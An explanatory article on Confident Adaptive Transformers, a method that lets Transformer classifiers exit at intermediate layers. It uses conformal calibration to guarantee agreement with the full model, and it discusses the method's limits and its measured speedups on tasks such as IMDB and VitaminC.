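# Confident Adaptive Transformers: stopping a model early with a guarantee of agreement with the full model

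## The problem: saving computation without changing the model's answers

Confident Adaptive Transformers (CATs) is a method for reducing the computation that Transformers, the neural networks behind most current language software, spend on easy inputs. It lets a model answer from an intermediate layer and skip the layers above it. The user sets a tolerance, say 5%, and the method guarantees that on average the model's answers will differ from the full model's on at most that share of inputs. Tal Schuster and Adam Fisch (equal first authors), Tommi Jaakkola and Regina Barzilay, then all at MIT, posted the preprint on 18 April 2021. They published the final paper, *Consistent Accelerated Inference via Confident Adaptive Transformers*, that November at EMNLP, a large conference on natural language processing.

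### Early heads and early exits

A Transformer splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token by a vector, or list of numbers. It then passes these vectors through a stack of layers, each of which computes new vectors from those of the layer below. The main model in the CATs experiments, Albert-xlarge, has 24 layers and vectors of 2,048 numbers. To make such a model classify texts, developers put an extra token at the start of the input and train a small network, called the head, on that token's vector after the last layer. The head ends in a softmax, which turns raw scores into probabilities, one per label, that sum to one.

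Every input, however simple, has to go through all 24 layers because the head uses only the last layer's output. This gets expensive at scale. *The Right Tool for the Job* (Schwartz, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2020) cites a report from Microsoft that processing Bing queries with BERT, a widely used Transformer at the time, took more than 2,000 GPUs at once.

Many inputs don't need that much work. Schuster and colleagues illustrate this with two examples from VitaminC, a fact-checking dataset where the model decides whether a passage supports a claim, refutes it or gives too little information. One claim is that all airports in Guyana were closed to international passenger flights until 1 May 2020, and the passage repeats it almost word for word. The other claim is that Deng Chao broke a sales record for a romantic drama, and the passage describes a film that broke the box-office record for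 mainland-produced romance films but doesn't mention Deng Chao.

Schuster and colleagues attach an early head, a smaller version of the final head, to each intermediate layer to see what the model would answer at that point. On the Guyana claim, all the early heads answer "supports", so the layers after the first don't change the prediction. On the Deng Chao claim, the answer changes between "refutes" and "not enough information" from layer to layer. An early exit stops the model at an intermediate layer and returns that layer's answer. This is safe at any layer for the Guyana claim, but for the Deng Chao claim it risks returning a different answer from the full model's. The difficulty is telling these two kinds of input apart while the model is still running.

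The full model, F, is the original Transformer run through all its layers, and the adaptive model, G, is the same Transformer but can exit early. Schuster and colleagues leave the weights of F unchanged when they train the early heads, so an input that reaches the last layer of G gets the same answer F would have given.

### The softmax cutoff and its faults

Early exits predate CATs. In *BranchyNet* (2017), a network with classifiers on side branches stops at the first branch whose output has low entropy, meaning the probabilities concentrate on few labels. Schwartz and colleagues applied a similar rule to BERT. They put classifiers at four depths of the 24-layer BERT-large (layers 0, 4, 12 and 23) and used each classifier's highest softmax probability as its confidence. If the confidence passes a cutoff, the model exits; otherwise it continues to the next classifier, reusing everything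 it has computed so far. The user sets the cutoff between 0, where the model always exits at the first classifier, and 1, where it always continues to the last.

This works rather well in practice. The model ran 80% faster than the standard one on AG, a dataset of news topics, and 40% faster on IMDB film reviews, with accuracy within 0.5% on both. But a user who sets a cutoff of 0.9 can't know in advance how many answers will change, and has to run the model to find out. There are also two reasons not to take the 0.9 literally.

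One problem is that the probability may be miscalibrated. A head is calibrated if, for example, it is right on 90% of the inputs to which it assigns 90% confidence. Neural networks are often miscalibrated, and *Performance Control in Early Exiting to Deploy Large Models* (2024) cites several studies in which larger models tend to be overconfident. Early heads can be badly miscalibrated. *Beyond Greedy Exits* (2025) reports that at the fourth layer of BERT-large, on a dataset with two labels, about 12% of inputs had a probability above 0.7 on the wrong label. With a cutoff of 0.7, the model would stop and give the wrong answer on all of these inputs.

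Schwartz and colleagues addressed this problem with a standard correction, temperature scaling, which divides the raw scores by a single number fitted on held-out data before the softmax. This makes confidence more accurate overall but does little about differences between labels. Their first head remained overconfident on business news and underconfident on technology news.

The other reason is that even a perfectly calibrated softmax probability estimates how likely the early answer is to be *correct*, while someone who wants to save computation without changing the model's behaviour needs to know whether it *matches the full model's answer*. Either can be true without the other. Suppose the early head gives its preferred label 55% on an ambiguous input, and the full model would choose the same label with about the same confidence. The remaining layers would not change the answer, but any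 sensible cutoff would still send the input through them. In the opposite case, the early head is confident and right but the full model is wrong, so stopping early changes the answer.

That opposite case is fairly common. Schwartz and colleagues compared their rule with an oracle that picks, for each input, the earliest head with the correct answer. The oracle beat the standard full-depth model by 1.8% on AG and by 6.9% on MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, so the full model gets some inputs wrong that a shallower head gets right. They also measured the rank correlation between the first head's confidence and whether all four heads agreed. It was between 0.36 and 0.47 on five datasets, where 1 would be a perfect match in ordering. Confidence therefore gives some information about agreement, but much less than one would want from the only signal in the system.

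An early head and the full model can be equally accurate yet give different answers. If each is right on 90% of inputs, they may agree on every input, or on only 80% if their errors never overlap.

### Agreement as the target

CATs therefore makes agreement itself the goal. Schuster and colleagues call the adaptive model ε-consistent if, for a new input X,

P(G(X) = F(X)) ≥ 1 − ε,

where ε is the tolerance. With ε = 0.05, G may disagree with F on an average of 500 inputs in 10,000. For regression, where the output is a number and exact equality is too much to ask, two predictions count as equal if they differ by no more than a margin fixed beforehand. If the task is to rate the similarity of two sentences from 0 to 5 and the margin is 0.5, then 3.2 and 3.6 are the same answer.

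The tolerance applies to all inputs, including those that never exit early. Inputs that never exit early always get the same answer as F, so every disagreement comes from an early exit. If half the inputs exit early and 5% of all inputs get a different answer from F's, the disagreement rate among early exits is 10%.

Consistency also limits how much accuracy G can lose. In the worst case, every disagreement falls on an input that F gets right, and accuracy drops by ε. The full Albert-xlarge model reaches 90.6% accuracy on VitaminC, so a tolerance of 5% leaves G with at least 85.6%. Schuster and colleagues describe the guarantee as preserving at least a 1 − ε fraction of F's performance. Read literally, this is slightly too strong, because 95% of 90.6% is 86.1%, and the definition of consistency guarantees only 85.6%.

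Agreement is a convenient target for two reasons. First, measuring it requires no labels, because one can check whether an early head is consistent on some text by running the full model on the same text and comparing the predictions. A company could therefore calibrate on its own incoming queries without paying annotators. Second, the target is always attainable, because a G that never exits early equals F and satisfies the definition for any ε. A target of 95% correct answers, by contrast, may be impossible for any exit rule to reach if the full model's accuracy is 90.6%.

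The drawback is that F's mistakes count as right answers. *Fast yet Safe* (2024), a later paper on early exits, defines a "consistency risk" by substituting the full model's outputs for the true labels, and notes that this measure depends little on how well the model performs. If F is biased or wrong about some kind of input, a consistent G will mostly be biased or wrong about it too.

CATs therefore needs a score that estimates agreement, which it gets from a small trained network called the consistency classifier. It also needs a threshold on that score that makes the inequality above true, and the guarantee comes from this threshold.

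### One fact about ranks

CATs sets the threshold for stopping early with conformal prediction, a way to turn any model's scores into statements with a chosen error rate. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, trace the method to work by Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and their collaborators in the late 1990s. It usually produces a set of candidate answers that contains the true one with, say, 95% probability. CATs uses it differently, but the underlying mathematics is the same and fits in a few lines.

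Suppose there are n calibration scores, which are numbers computed on held-out examples, and one new score computed in the same way on a new input. Write S₍ₖ₎ for the k-th smallest of the n calibration scores. Then

P(new score ≤ S₍ₖ₎) ≥ k/(n + 1).

To see why, suppose there are four calibration scores and a new one, all different. If nothing sets the new score apart from the others, it is equally likely to take any of the five places in sorted order. It is therefore below the largest calibration score with probability 4/5, which is the inequality for n = 4 and k = 4. In general, the new score is at or below S₍ₖ₎ exactly when it takes one of the first k of the n + 1 places, and each place has probability 1/(n + 1).

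The result still holds when scores are tied. The proof in *Conformal Prediction for Distribution-to-Distribution Regression* (2026) orders tied scores at random, so the new score is equally likely to take any place. If it takes one of the first k places, it is at or below S₍ₖ₎. With ties, it can also equal S₍ₖ₎ from a later place. This is why the probability is "at least" the stated value in general, and equal to it when all scores differ.

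To use this fact, we first choose the error rate ε and then solve for k, which is (1 − ε)(n + 1), rounded up. With 99 calibration scores and ε = 0.05, the cutoff is the 95th smallest score. With fewer than 19 scores at the same ε, k exceeds n, so the cutoff is infinity by convention.

The inequality holds however poor the scores are, even if they come from a badly trained network. Poor scores make the cutoff less useful, which for CATs means that fewer inputs exit early, but the guaranteed agreement with the full model is unaffected.

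The argument requires that nothing set the new score apart from the calibration scores. Formally, the examples must be exchangeable, meaning that their joint distribution stays the same under any reordering. Independent draws from one source are exchangeable, and so are draws without replacement from a fixed pool, even though they are not independent. If someone shuffles a pile of film reviews and calibrates on the first thousand, the next review is exchangeable with them. If the calibration reviews date from 2019 and the new ones come from a different website years later, there is no reason to assume exchangeability, and the argument no longer supports the inequality.

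The guarantee is also marginal, meaning that it averages over the draw of both the calibration set and the new input. It doesn't hold separately for each calibration set. An unlucky sample gives a cutoff that is too lenient, and that cutoff is then used for every later input. For independent data without ties, Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the true success rate varies across calibration sets with mean 1 − ε and variance ε(1 − ε)/(n + 2), where n is the number of calibration scores. For a 95% target, the standard deviation is about 2.2 percentage points with 99 scores and about 0.7 with 999. A larger calibration set therefore tends to bring the true success rate closer to the target, even though the average guarantee is the same.

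The guarantee also does not hold for each input or each kind of input. Imagine that 80% of the claims sent to a fact-checking model resemble the one about Guyana's airports, and that G agrees with F on 99% of those. The other 20% resemble the one about Deng Chao, and G agrees with F on only 79% of them. Overall agreement is 95%, so the guarantee at ε = 0.05 holds, even though G changes about one in five of F's answers on the hard claims.

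## How CATs decides when to stop

CATs starts from a Transformer already trained for a task, such as fact-checking. Schuster and colleagues freeze its weights and add an early head and a consistency classifier to every intermediate layer.

### Training the two networks

The early head takes the vector of the extra token at the start of the input. In Albert-xlarge, this vector has 2,048 numbers. The head reduces them to 32 and computes the label probabilities from those, so with three labels it has only about 66,000 weights.

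Freezing the full model makes the early heads worse than they could be. In *BERxiT*, Xin, Tang and colleagues (2021) compared freezing with training the shared layers and all the heads together. Freezing gave the best scores at the last layer but much lower scores at the layers below, especially on the bigger datasets. This loss is hard to avoid here because joint training would also change F's own answers, which the user wants to keep.

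The consistency classifier at each layer has five inputs:

- the 32 numbers inside the early head
- the head's current prediction
- the predictions of the heads at earlier layers
- the probability of the head's top label
- the margin between that probability and the runner-up's

The last two exist only for classification. The earlier predictions add information that a single layer's softmax lacks. If the answer has kept changing from layer to layer, as it did on the Deng Chao claim, a head's high confidence is less reliable.

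The classifier learns to predict whether an early head's answer matches F's, with matches labeled 1 and mismatches labeled 0. On a new input, the adaptive model G runs the head and the classifier after each layer and exits at the first layer where the classifier's score exceeds a threshold, τ. If no early layer's score exceeds τ, G runs to the final layer.

Xin and colleagues presented a similar component at a conference that opened on 19 April 2021, the day after the CATs preprint appeared. Their "learning-to-exit" module is a one-layer network, shared by all the layers, that turns a layer's vector into a score between 0 and 1. The model exits when the score passes a threshold. Like the softmax cutoff, the score is mismatched with agreement, because they train the module to predict whether the head's answer is correct rather than whether it matches the full model's answer. The user picks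 the threshold, and the method provides no guarantee.

### Tuning on a development set

The consistency score is itself the output of a neural network, so a score of 0.9 may be as miscalibrated as a softmax probability. The obvious remedy is to try many thresholds on a held-out development set and keep the lowest one at which G disagrees with F on at most a fraction ε of the inputs.

This can fail because the development set is a sample. Suppose the tolerance is 5%, the development set has 100 inputs, and some threshold has a true disagreement rate of 6%. About 44% of such development sets will contain five or fewer disagreements, and the threshold will pass on those sets. Tuning also keeps the lowest passing threshold, which favours thresholds whose disagreement rate happens to be lower on this sample than it truly is.

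More data reduces the problem. *Fast yet Safe* reports that, for its losses, the tuned threshold already matches one with a proven average guarantee at around 100 examples. Tuning will therefore often come close to the target. But someone who asked for 95% agreement gets an estimate instead of a bound, and the estimate comes from the same sample used to choose the threshold.

### Predicting which layers to avoid

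Conformal prediction can supply the bound, but Schuster and colleagues have to turn it around first. For an input x, let I(x) be the set of inconsistent layers, meaning the early layers whose heads disagree with F. On calibration inputs one can find I(x) by running the full model. On a new input it is unknown, so CATs predicts a set C(x) that should contain it. C(x) consists of the early layers with scores at or below τ, and calibration chooses τ so that

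P(I(X) ⊆ C(X)) ≥ 1 − ε.

G then exits at the first layer outside C(x).

CATs predicts the inconsistent layers rather than the consistent ones because a conformal guarantee covers whether the set contains all the layers it targets, not whether it contains others as well. A set built to contain every consistent layer may also contain inconsistent ones, and G could exit at one of them. If a set built to contain every inconsistent layer also contains consistent ones, G only runs longer than necessary.

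The proof that this gives consistency is short. Suppose C(x) contains all of I(x). If G exits early, it does so at a layer outside C(x). That layer is then outside I(x) as well, so its head agrees with F. If every early layer is in C(x), G runs to the last layer and gives F's answer anyway. Either way G(x) = F(x), and therefore

P(G(X) = F(X)) ≥ P(I(X) ⊆ C(X)) ≥ 1 − ε.

The same bound holds if the model exits at any layer outside C(x), not just the first, so an operator with spare computing power could let some inputs run to a later such layer. *Selection-Safe Conformal Early Exit* (Habib and Shihab, 2026) makes the equivalent point about a related method, which returns a set of labels meant to contain the true one. Once that method is calibrated, the operator can change the stopping policy without calibrating again.

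### One threshold per layer, or one for all

The fact about ranks applies only when each calibration example has one score, but an input to a 24-layer model can have up to 23 inconsistent layers. Schuster and colleagues give two ways to handle this.

*Independent calibration* sets a separate threshold for each layer. For layer 5, the threshold is a high quantile of the layer-5 scores of the calibration inputs on which the fifth head disagrees with F. Each layer has to meet a stricter level than the user's ε because errors at different layers can add up. Habib and Shihab construct the worst case, in which every exit is confidently wrong on a different slice of the inputs. With ten exits and slices of 5%, a model that stops at the first confident exit is wrong on half the inputs.

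Independent calibration therefore divides ε among the 23 early layers. The chance that any inconsistent layer gets past its threshold is then at most the sum of the shares, which is ε. With ε = 0.1 and an even split, each layer gets about 0.43%. By the rank formula, a layer's threshold is finite only if

(n + 1) × 0.1/23 ≥ 1,

which requires n to be at least 229. This n counts only the inputs on which that layer *disagrees* with F. If a head near the top disagrees on 2% of inputs, collecting 229 disagreements takes about 11,450 calibration inputs, and until then nothing can exit there. The layers that agree with F most often need the most data.

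*Shared calibration* does not need to divide ε, because it keeps only one number per example, the highest score M(x) among the example's inconsistent layers. All of those layers score at or below τ exactly when M(x) does, and in that case C(x) contains I(x). The rank fact therefore applies directly to M, with a single quantile and the whole of ε.

Suppose one calibration input has three inconsistent layers, with scores 0.30, 0.62 and 0.55. Its record is the largest, 0.62. With 19 such records and ε = 0.1, the required rank is 0.9 × 20 = 18, so τ is the 18th smallest record, say 0.93. A new input scores 0.40 at layer 1, 0.81 at layer 2 and 0.95 at layer 3. It exits at layer 3, the first score above τ, and skips the remaining 21 layers. With only 8 records, the required rank would be 0.9 × 9 = 8.1, rounded up to 9. There is no ninth record, so τ is infinite and no input exits early. Shared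 calibration therefore needs at least 9 records, while independent calibration needs at least 229 for each layer.

Shared calibration also takes advantage of overlap between the layers' errors. An input that causes an error at layer 5 will often cause one at layer 6 too. Dividing ε across layers counts both errors, while taking the maximum counts the input once. Habib and Shihab's method also takes a maximum over layers, and they compared it with a version that divides the error rate, using an image classifier with 24 exits and 100 classes. With 100 calibration images, the divided version had an infinite threshold and always returned all 100 classes, while the version with the maximum returned about three on average.

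Because all layers share a single threshold, one bad layer affects all the others. If the classifier at layer 2 gives high scores to wrong answers, it raises M for many calibration inputs, which raises τ for every layer. Habib and Shihab warn that a poor shallow layer can eliminate the compute savings.

### Where the guarantee is looser than it needs to be

Shared calibration takes its quantile only over inputs with at least one inconsistent layer, so it leaves out inputs such as the Guyana claim, where every head agrees with F. Excluding such inputs makes the method more cautious than the tolerance requires. The calculation below follows from the definitions, but Schuster and colleagues do not state it.

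Let π be the share of inputs that have at least one inconsistent layer. A new input of this kind is exchangeable with the recorded ones, so G disagrees with F on it with probability at most ε. On any other input, G agrees with F wherever it exits. Therefore

P(G(X) ≠ F(X)) ≤ π × ε + (1 − π) × 0 = πε.

If 40% of inputs have an inconsistent layer, a user who sets a tolerance of 10% gets at most 4% disagreement. The user was willing to accept 10%, so the model does more computation than that tolerance requires.

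A simple fix is to keep the discarded inputs and set M(x) to minus infinity for them. These inputs have no inconsistent layers, so C(x) contains I(x) whatever τ is, and M(x) ≤ τ also holds. The rank fact then applies to all inputs, and P(G(X) = F(X)) ≥ 1 − ε still holds.

Including inputs with no inconsistent layer can only lower the threshold or leave it unchanged. Suppose the 19 records above came from 49 calibration inputs, and the other 30 had no inconsistent layer. The required rank is 0.9 × 50 = 45. The first 30 places all hold minus infinity, so τ is the 15th smallest of the 19 records instead of the 18th. If the 19 records had come from 199 inputs, 180 inputs would have no inconsistent layer, and the required rank would also be 180. The threshold would then be minus infinity, and every input would exit at layer 1. The 10% tolerance allows this because fewer than 10% of the calibration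 inputs had any layer that could change the answer.

Discarding bounds disagreement among the inputs where exiting early is risky, which some users may prefer. It also keeps overall disagreement within ε if the share π of such inputs rises, as long as their scores keep the same distribution, because πε never exceeds ε. If the records include minus infinity instead, a rise in π could push disagreement above the tolerance.

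Schuster and colleagues give another reason the method is conservative, which is that C(x) has to contain *every* inconsistent layer, although G exits only once. Suppose layer 3 agrees with F and scores 0.90, while layer 7 disagrees and scores 0.95. With τ = 0.85, G exits at layer 3 and gives F's answer. Calibration still counts this input as a failure, because its recorded score is layer 7's 0.95, which is above τ.

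If only disagreement at the exit G takes were counted, a stricter threshold could introduce a disagreement. In this example, raising τ to 0.93 makes G pass layer 3, exit at layer 7 and disagree with F. Once the condition M(x) ≤ τ is true, however, it stays true as τ rises, and the rank argument relies on this. *Fast yet Safe* bounds disagreement at the exit taken, but it assumes that the model's average loss does not increase from one exit to the next.

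### What the guarantee leaves out

The tolerance applies to an average over inputs, so agreement can be much lower on hard inputs than on easy ones. No refinement of the method can fully remove this problem. In *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) recount an earlier result about prediction intervals. A method that guarantees its coverage level at every individual input, whatever the data distribution, must produce intervals of infinite expected length at almost every input whose individual probability is zero. The counterpart in CATs would be a model that never exits early. They also show that guaranteeing the level for every subgroup above some minimum size is hardly easier. For a 5% error rate in every subgroup that makes up at least 10% of the population, a method can do little better than require a 0.5% error rate overall.

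Angelopoulos and colleagues show that when groups can be named in advance, setting a separate threshold for each restores the guarantee within each. A company could, for example, calibrate separately on product reviews and film reviews, but each group would need enough calibration data of its own. Habib and Shihab tried separate thresholds for label coverage on BoolQ, a dataset of yes/no questions, with a target of 90%. Coverage in the hardest group rose from 81.1% to 89.5%. In a hard group from the film-review dataset SST-2, with only 72 calibration examples, it rose from 66.9% to 80.5%.

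The tolerance is also an average over calibration sets, so the guarantee does not ensure that nearly every calibration set gives a good enough threshold. The CATs paper's abstract might suggest that stronger guarantee, because it promises consistency "with high confidence". A beta distribution determines how often an unfavourable calibration set occurs, as *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) explains.

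For the 19 records in the example, this distribution implies that about 42% of calibration sets give a true success rate below 90%, and about 8% give one below 80%. Success here means that, for an input with inconsistent layers, all of those layers are at or below τ, so agreement with F is higher. With 999 records, just under half of calibration sets still fall short of 90%, but rarely by more than two points. To guard against an unlucky calibration set, a user can calibrate at a somewhat stricter level than the target. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the margin needed shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of records, provided that the examples are independent and not merely exchangeable.

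The guarantee also no longer holds if the inputs change after calibration, and disagreement can then exceed the tolerance unnoticed. Retraining the full model, a head or a consistency classifier also invalidates the old threshold. Checking for these problems takes little effort because F provides the reference answers. An operator can run a random sample of recent inputs through all the layers, count how often the early answer differs from F's, and calibrate again if it differs too often.

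## What the experiments found

Schuster and colleagues tested CATs with Albert-xlarge on four tasks. On IMDB the model decides whether a film review is positive or negative, on VitaminC it checks a claim against a passage, and on AG News it sorts articles by topic. On STS-B it rates the similarity of two sentences from 0 to 5, and ratings within 0.5 of each other count as agreeing.

Confident Adaptive Transformers splits the test data at random 25 times, each time using 80% to set the threshold and 20% to measure performance, and averages the results. A random split makes the two parts exchangeable, so the guarantee's assumption holds by design. The experiments can therefore show how much computation CATs saves under that assumption, but not what happens when inputs change after calibration.

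These 2021 results are for encoder models, which read a text and return a label or a number instead of writing text. Schuster and colleagues also ran the method on Albert-base, a smaller model, and on RoBERTa-large. Each of RoBERTa-large's 24 layers has its own weights, while Albert's layers all share one set.

### Agreement and layers

The table gives the results for shared calibration with the consistency classifier. STS-B has no accuracy figures because its answers are numbers.

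| Task | Tolerance | Agreement with F | Accuracy of G | Accuracy of F | Average layers (of 24) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 5% | 97.15% | 92.71% | 94.0% | 10.83 |
| IMDB | 10% | 94.36% | 90.78% | 94.0% | 9.01 |
| VitaminC | 5% | 96.91% | 89.01% | 90.6% | 16.79 |
| VitaminC | 10% | 93.83% | 86.89% | 90.6% | 15.33 |
| AG News | 5% | 97.08% | 92.50% | 94.4% | 10.17 |
| AG News | 10% | 94.29% | 90.26% | 94.4% | 8.35 |
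| STS-B | 5% | 96.42% | – | – | 17.64 |
| STS-B | 10% | 92.65% | – | – | 17.29 |

Agreement exceeds the target in every row. The savings depend heavily on the task. IMDB and AG News have many easy inputs and need fewer than half the layers, while STS-B needs more than 17 layers even at the looser tolerance. Most of the saving comes from the first 5% of tolerance. Going from 5% to 10% saves less than two more layers on every task and lowers accuracy by about two points on each of the three classification tasks.

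Schuster and colleagues compared this method with several other rules. The static rule stops every input at the same layer, the first one that reaches the target agreement on the calibration data. Of the two cutoff rules, one exits when the softmax probability reaches 1 − ε, and the other when the consistency classifier's score does. None of these three rules has a guarantee. The next table shows the average number of layers used at a tolerance of 10%, with agreement in brackets.

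| Rule | IMDB | VitaminC | AG News | STS-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static | 14.00 (90.82%) | 19.00 (92.57%) | 14.00 (90.88%) | 20.00 (92.51%) |
| Softmax cutoff | 14.71 (98.88%) | 18.91 (99.05%) | 19.53 (99.68%) | – |
| Classifier cutoff | 15.30 (99.75%) | 18.45 (99.10%) | 13.50 (98.90%) | 18.53 (99.19%) |
| Independent calibration, classifier | 14.85 (99.39%) | 18.50 (98.29%) | 17.65 (99.60%) | 20.26 (97.77%) |
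| Shared calibration, softmax | 10.30 (94.34%) | 16.40 (93.73%) | 10.79 (94.50%) | – |
| Shared calibration, classifier | 9.01 (94.36%) | 15.33 (93.83%) | 8.35 (94.29%) | 17.29 (92.65%) |

With a softmax cutoff of 0.9, early predictions disagreed with the full model about 1% of the time or less, although the cutoff might seem to allow 10%. The cutoff rules use more layers largely because they leave most of the tolerance unused. Independent calibration has the same problem because it divides the tolerance among 23 layers. On STS-B, it uses slightly more layers than the static rule.

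Most of the reduction in layers comes from a well-chosen threshold. On IMDB, calibrating the softmax score instead of using the 0.9 cutoff reduces the average from 14.71 layers to 10.30, and switching to the learned score reduces it to 9.01. On AG News, the same two changes reduce it from 19.53 to 10.79 and then to 8.35. Someone who tuned the softmax cutoff by hand could probably get much of this reduction too, but without the guarantee.

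### From layers to time

The percentage of time saved is smaller than the percentage of layers skipped, because the early-exit model G also runs an early head and a consistency classifier after each layer. On an Nvidia A100 GPU, Schuster and colleagues measured 22.32 ms for a full pass of Albert-xlarge. Each layer takes 0.85 ms, and the embedding layer and final head together take 1.95 ms. Each early head adds 0.20 ms and each consistency classifier adds 0.11 ms.

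In a simple implementation, which runs these one after another, an input that exits at layer L takes about

1.95 + L × (0.85 + 0.20 + 0.11) ms.

This equals 22.32 ms at L ≈ 17.6, so G saves time only if its average exit layer is below that. The softmax score needs no consistency classifier, which raises the break-even point to about 19.5. The added networks take over a third as long to run as one layer, even though together they need only about 68,000 multiply-and-add operations, against roughly 12 billion for the layer on a 256-token input. GPUs take a roughly fixed time to start each operation, however small it is.

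At a tolerance of 10%, Schuster and colleagues calculated the times in the first two columns below, as percentages of a full pass. They give no time for the static rule, so the last column is calculated from the same component timings.

| Task | Shared calibration, classifier | Shared calibration, softmax | Static (derived) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 54.53% | 56.16% | about 62% |
| AG News | 51.10% | 58.47% | about 62% |
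| VitaminC | 87.38% | 84.86% | about 81% |
| STS-B | 97.56% | – | about 85% |

CATs roughly halves the running time on IMDB and AG News. On VitaminC and STS-B, cutting the model off at a fixed layer would be faster than CATs in this implementation. The fixed cut is also slightly more accurate on VitaminC, at 87.80% against 86.89%, although it agrees with the full model a little less often. On STS-B, the average exit layer at a tolerance of 5% is 17.64, so CATs saves close to no time.

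Schuster and colleagues also estimate a 2.7-fold speedup for a concurrent implementation, in which the head and classifier for one layer run while the GPU computes the next. Unlike the component timings, this figure is a projection, and it is essentially the ratio of layers, 24 to 9. Even if the heads and classifiers added no time, the fixed 1.95 ms would remain, and the speedup on IMDB would be about 2.3. Concurrency would still change the comparison with the static rule, because VitaminC would take about 67% of the full model's time.

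These figures are times per input, but GPUs often process many inputs together. In *LEAP*, Kapadia, Mishra and colleagues (2026) timed a 12-layer encoder that exits when its vectors stop changing much from layer to layer. Early exits reduced the number of layers run by a factor of 1.80. The measured speedup was 1.61 for single inputs, 1.32 for batches of 8 and 1.24 for batches of 32, since processing inputs in parallel spreads the time for each layer across the batch. With a very strict exit threshold, the checks took more time than the exits saved, and the model ran at 0.69 times its normal speed.

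Kapadia and colleagues also found that this exit rule has almost no benefit for some models. Developers often compress a large model by training a smaller one to imitate it layer by layer. all-MiniLM-L12-v2, a widely used encoder compressed this way, never exited early because its vectors kept changing up to the last layer. CATs uses trained heads instead of this convergence test, so the result doesn't transfer directly, but it is a reason to check whether a compressed model can exit early before building a system that depends on it.

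### How much the score matters

The guarantee holds for any score, and Schuster and colleagues checked this with a random score. On the IMDB development set at a tolerance of 10%, the random score kept agreement above the target but used 19.21 layers on average, compared with 8.80 for the learned score. Once the early heads' running time is included, the random score saves almost no time.

The score has to rank risky exits below safe ones, but it doesn't have to be accurate as a probability, because shared calibration uses only ranks. Squaring every score, for example, would move the threshold too, and the model would still exit at the same points. How well a score is calibrated and how well it works for deciding when to stop are therefore separate properties, though people often treat them as one.

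In *Rethinking Calibration for Early-Exit Neural Networks*, Kubaty, Szatkowski and colleagues (2026) found that better calibration does not always make early exits more accurate in image classifiers that use ordinary cutoffs. In one experiment, they tested ResNet-34 on a dataset with 200 classes. When limited to half the full computation, the network's accuracy was 62.4% with the raw softmax, 63.0% after temperature scaling of each head, and 64.1% with a learned stopping score. Yet the learned score had the worst calibration error of the three, with an average gap between confidence and accuracy of 0.26, compared with 0.02 for temperature scaling.

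That comparison is a little unfair to calibration, because the learned score isn't trying to predict accuracy. Kubaty and colleagues train it to recommend stopping if the current answer is right or if no later head would be right either, so it should be high on hopeless inputs. But they also made the heads of another image network overconfident, and the overconfident version was more accurate than the calibrated one for the same computation. They also trained the same small network to predict only whether the current answer was right. This reached 63.5% on the ResNet-34 test, so the choice of target accounts for part of the improvement.

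Kubaty and colleagues use a target similar to the one in CATs, but the two differ when an early head and the full model give different wrong answers. Kubaty and colleagues would stop, since more computation won't produce a correct answer, while CATs should continue because stopping would change the full model's answer. Their target also requires labels, which CATs doesn't need for its consistency classifier.

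Better scores for language encoders have appeared since 2021. In *Improving Prediction Certainty Estimation for Reliable Early Exiting via Null Space Projection*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that softmax-type rules err more by stopping on wrong answers than by continuing past right ones. A head's label scores depend on only part of the layer's vector, and they argue that a large remainder is a sign of uncertainty. Their score adds the relative size of that remainder to the usual label scores. On GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks, they report an average speedup of 2.19 times with little loss of quality. They offer no guarantee, but their score could be used in CATs's calibration.

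### The tolerance that goes unused

With shared calibration and the learned score, observed disagreement on IMDB was 57% of the tolerance at ε = 0.05 and 56% at ε = 0.10. The figures were 62% at both tolerances on VitaminC, 58% and 57% on AG News, and 72% and 74% on STS-B. The ratio varied by task but hardly changed between the two tolerances.

The slack arises because calibration leaves out inputs with no inconsistent layer and counts errors at layers where G doesn't exit. Let π again be the share of inputs with an inconsistent layer, and let r be the share of calibration-type failures in which G actually exits at a wrong layer. Ignoring rounding, the disagreement rate is then

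π × ε × r,

and the ratio of disagreement to tolerance is π × r. A ratio of 0.56 on IMDB could mean that 56% of reviews have an inconsistent layer and every failure changes the answer. It could equally mean that 80% have one and 70% of failures change the answer. The ratio alone can't separate these cases.

The difference matters for anyone trying to recover the unused tolerance, because including the discarded inputs in the calibration would recover all of it in the first case but only part of it in the second. Measuring π requires running all the heads on the calibration set, but no labels. Since r can't exceed 1, the figures imply that for at least about 56% of IMDB reviews, some early head disagrees with F.

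Tuning the threshold on a development set avoids most of this slack because it counts only the disagreements that occur. On the IMDB development set at a tolerance of 10%, the tuned threshold used 7.13 layers, against 8.80 for shared calibration, and came close to the target, but without a guarantee. In the simple implementation, the extra 1.67 layers take about 1.9 ms per review, or 9% of a full pass. Most of the extra layers probably come from the particular event that CATs controls rather than from having a guarantee, since the threshold in *Fast yet Safe* also has a guarantee and nearly matches the tuned threshold.

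### What agreement implies for accuracy

G's accuracy can fall at most ε below F's, so a tolerance of 10% guarantees at least 84% accuracy on IMDB. Schuster and colleagues state a slightly higher bound, (1 − ε) times F's accuracy, which would follow if G changed at most a fraction ε of the answers F gets *right*.

The IMDB reviews have only two labels, so whenever G and F disagree, one of them is right. At a tolerance of 10%, G disagrees with F on 564 reviews in 10,000 and is right on 322 fewer than F. It must therefore change about 443 of F's right answers and 121 of its wrong ones. Since F gets 9,400 reviews right and 600 wrong, G changes about 5% of its right answers and 20% of its wrong ones. G is thus more likely to disagree with F on reviews that F gets wrong, and its accuracy of 90.78% is well above both bounds.

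Two scores can give nearly the same agreement but different accuracy. On AG News at a tolerance of 10%, the softmax score gives 94.50% agreement and 92.01% accuracy, while the learned score gives 94.29% agreement and 90.26% accuracy. The learned score uses fewer layers, 8.35 against 10.79. IMDB shows the same pattern, and there the early-exit model corrects about 170 of the full model's errors per 10,000 reviews with the softmax score, compared with 121 with the learned score. This makes sense because the softmax score estimates correctness, while the learned score estimates agreement with the full model.

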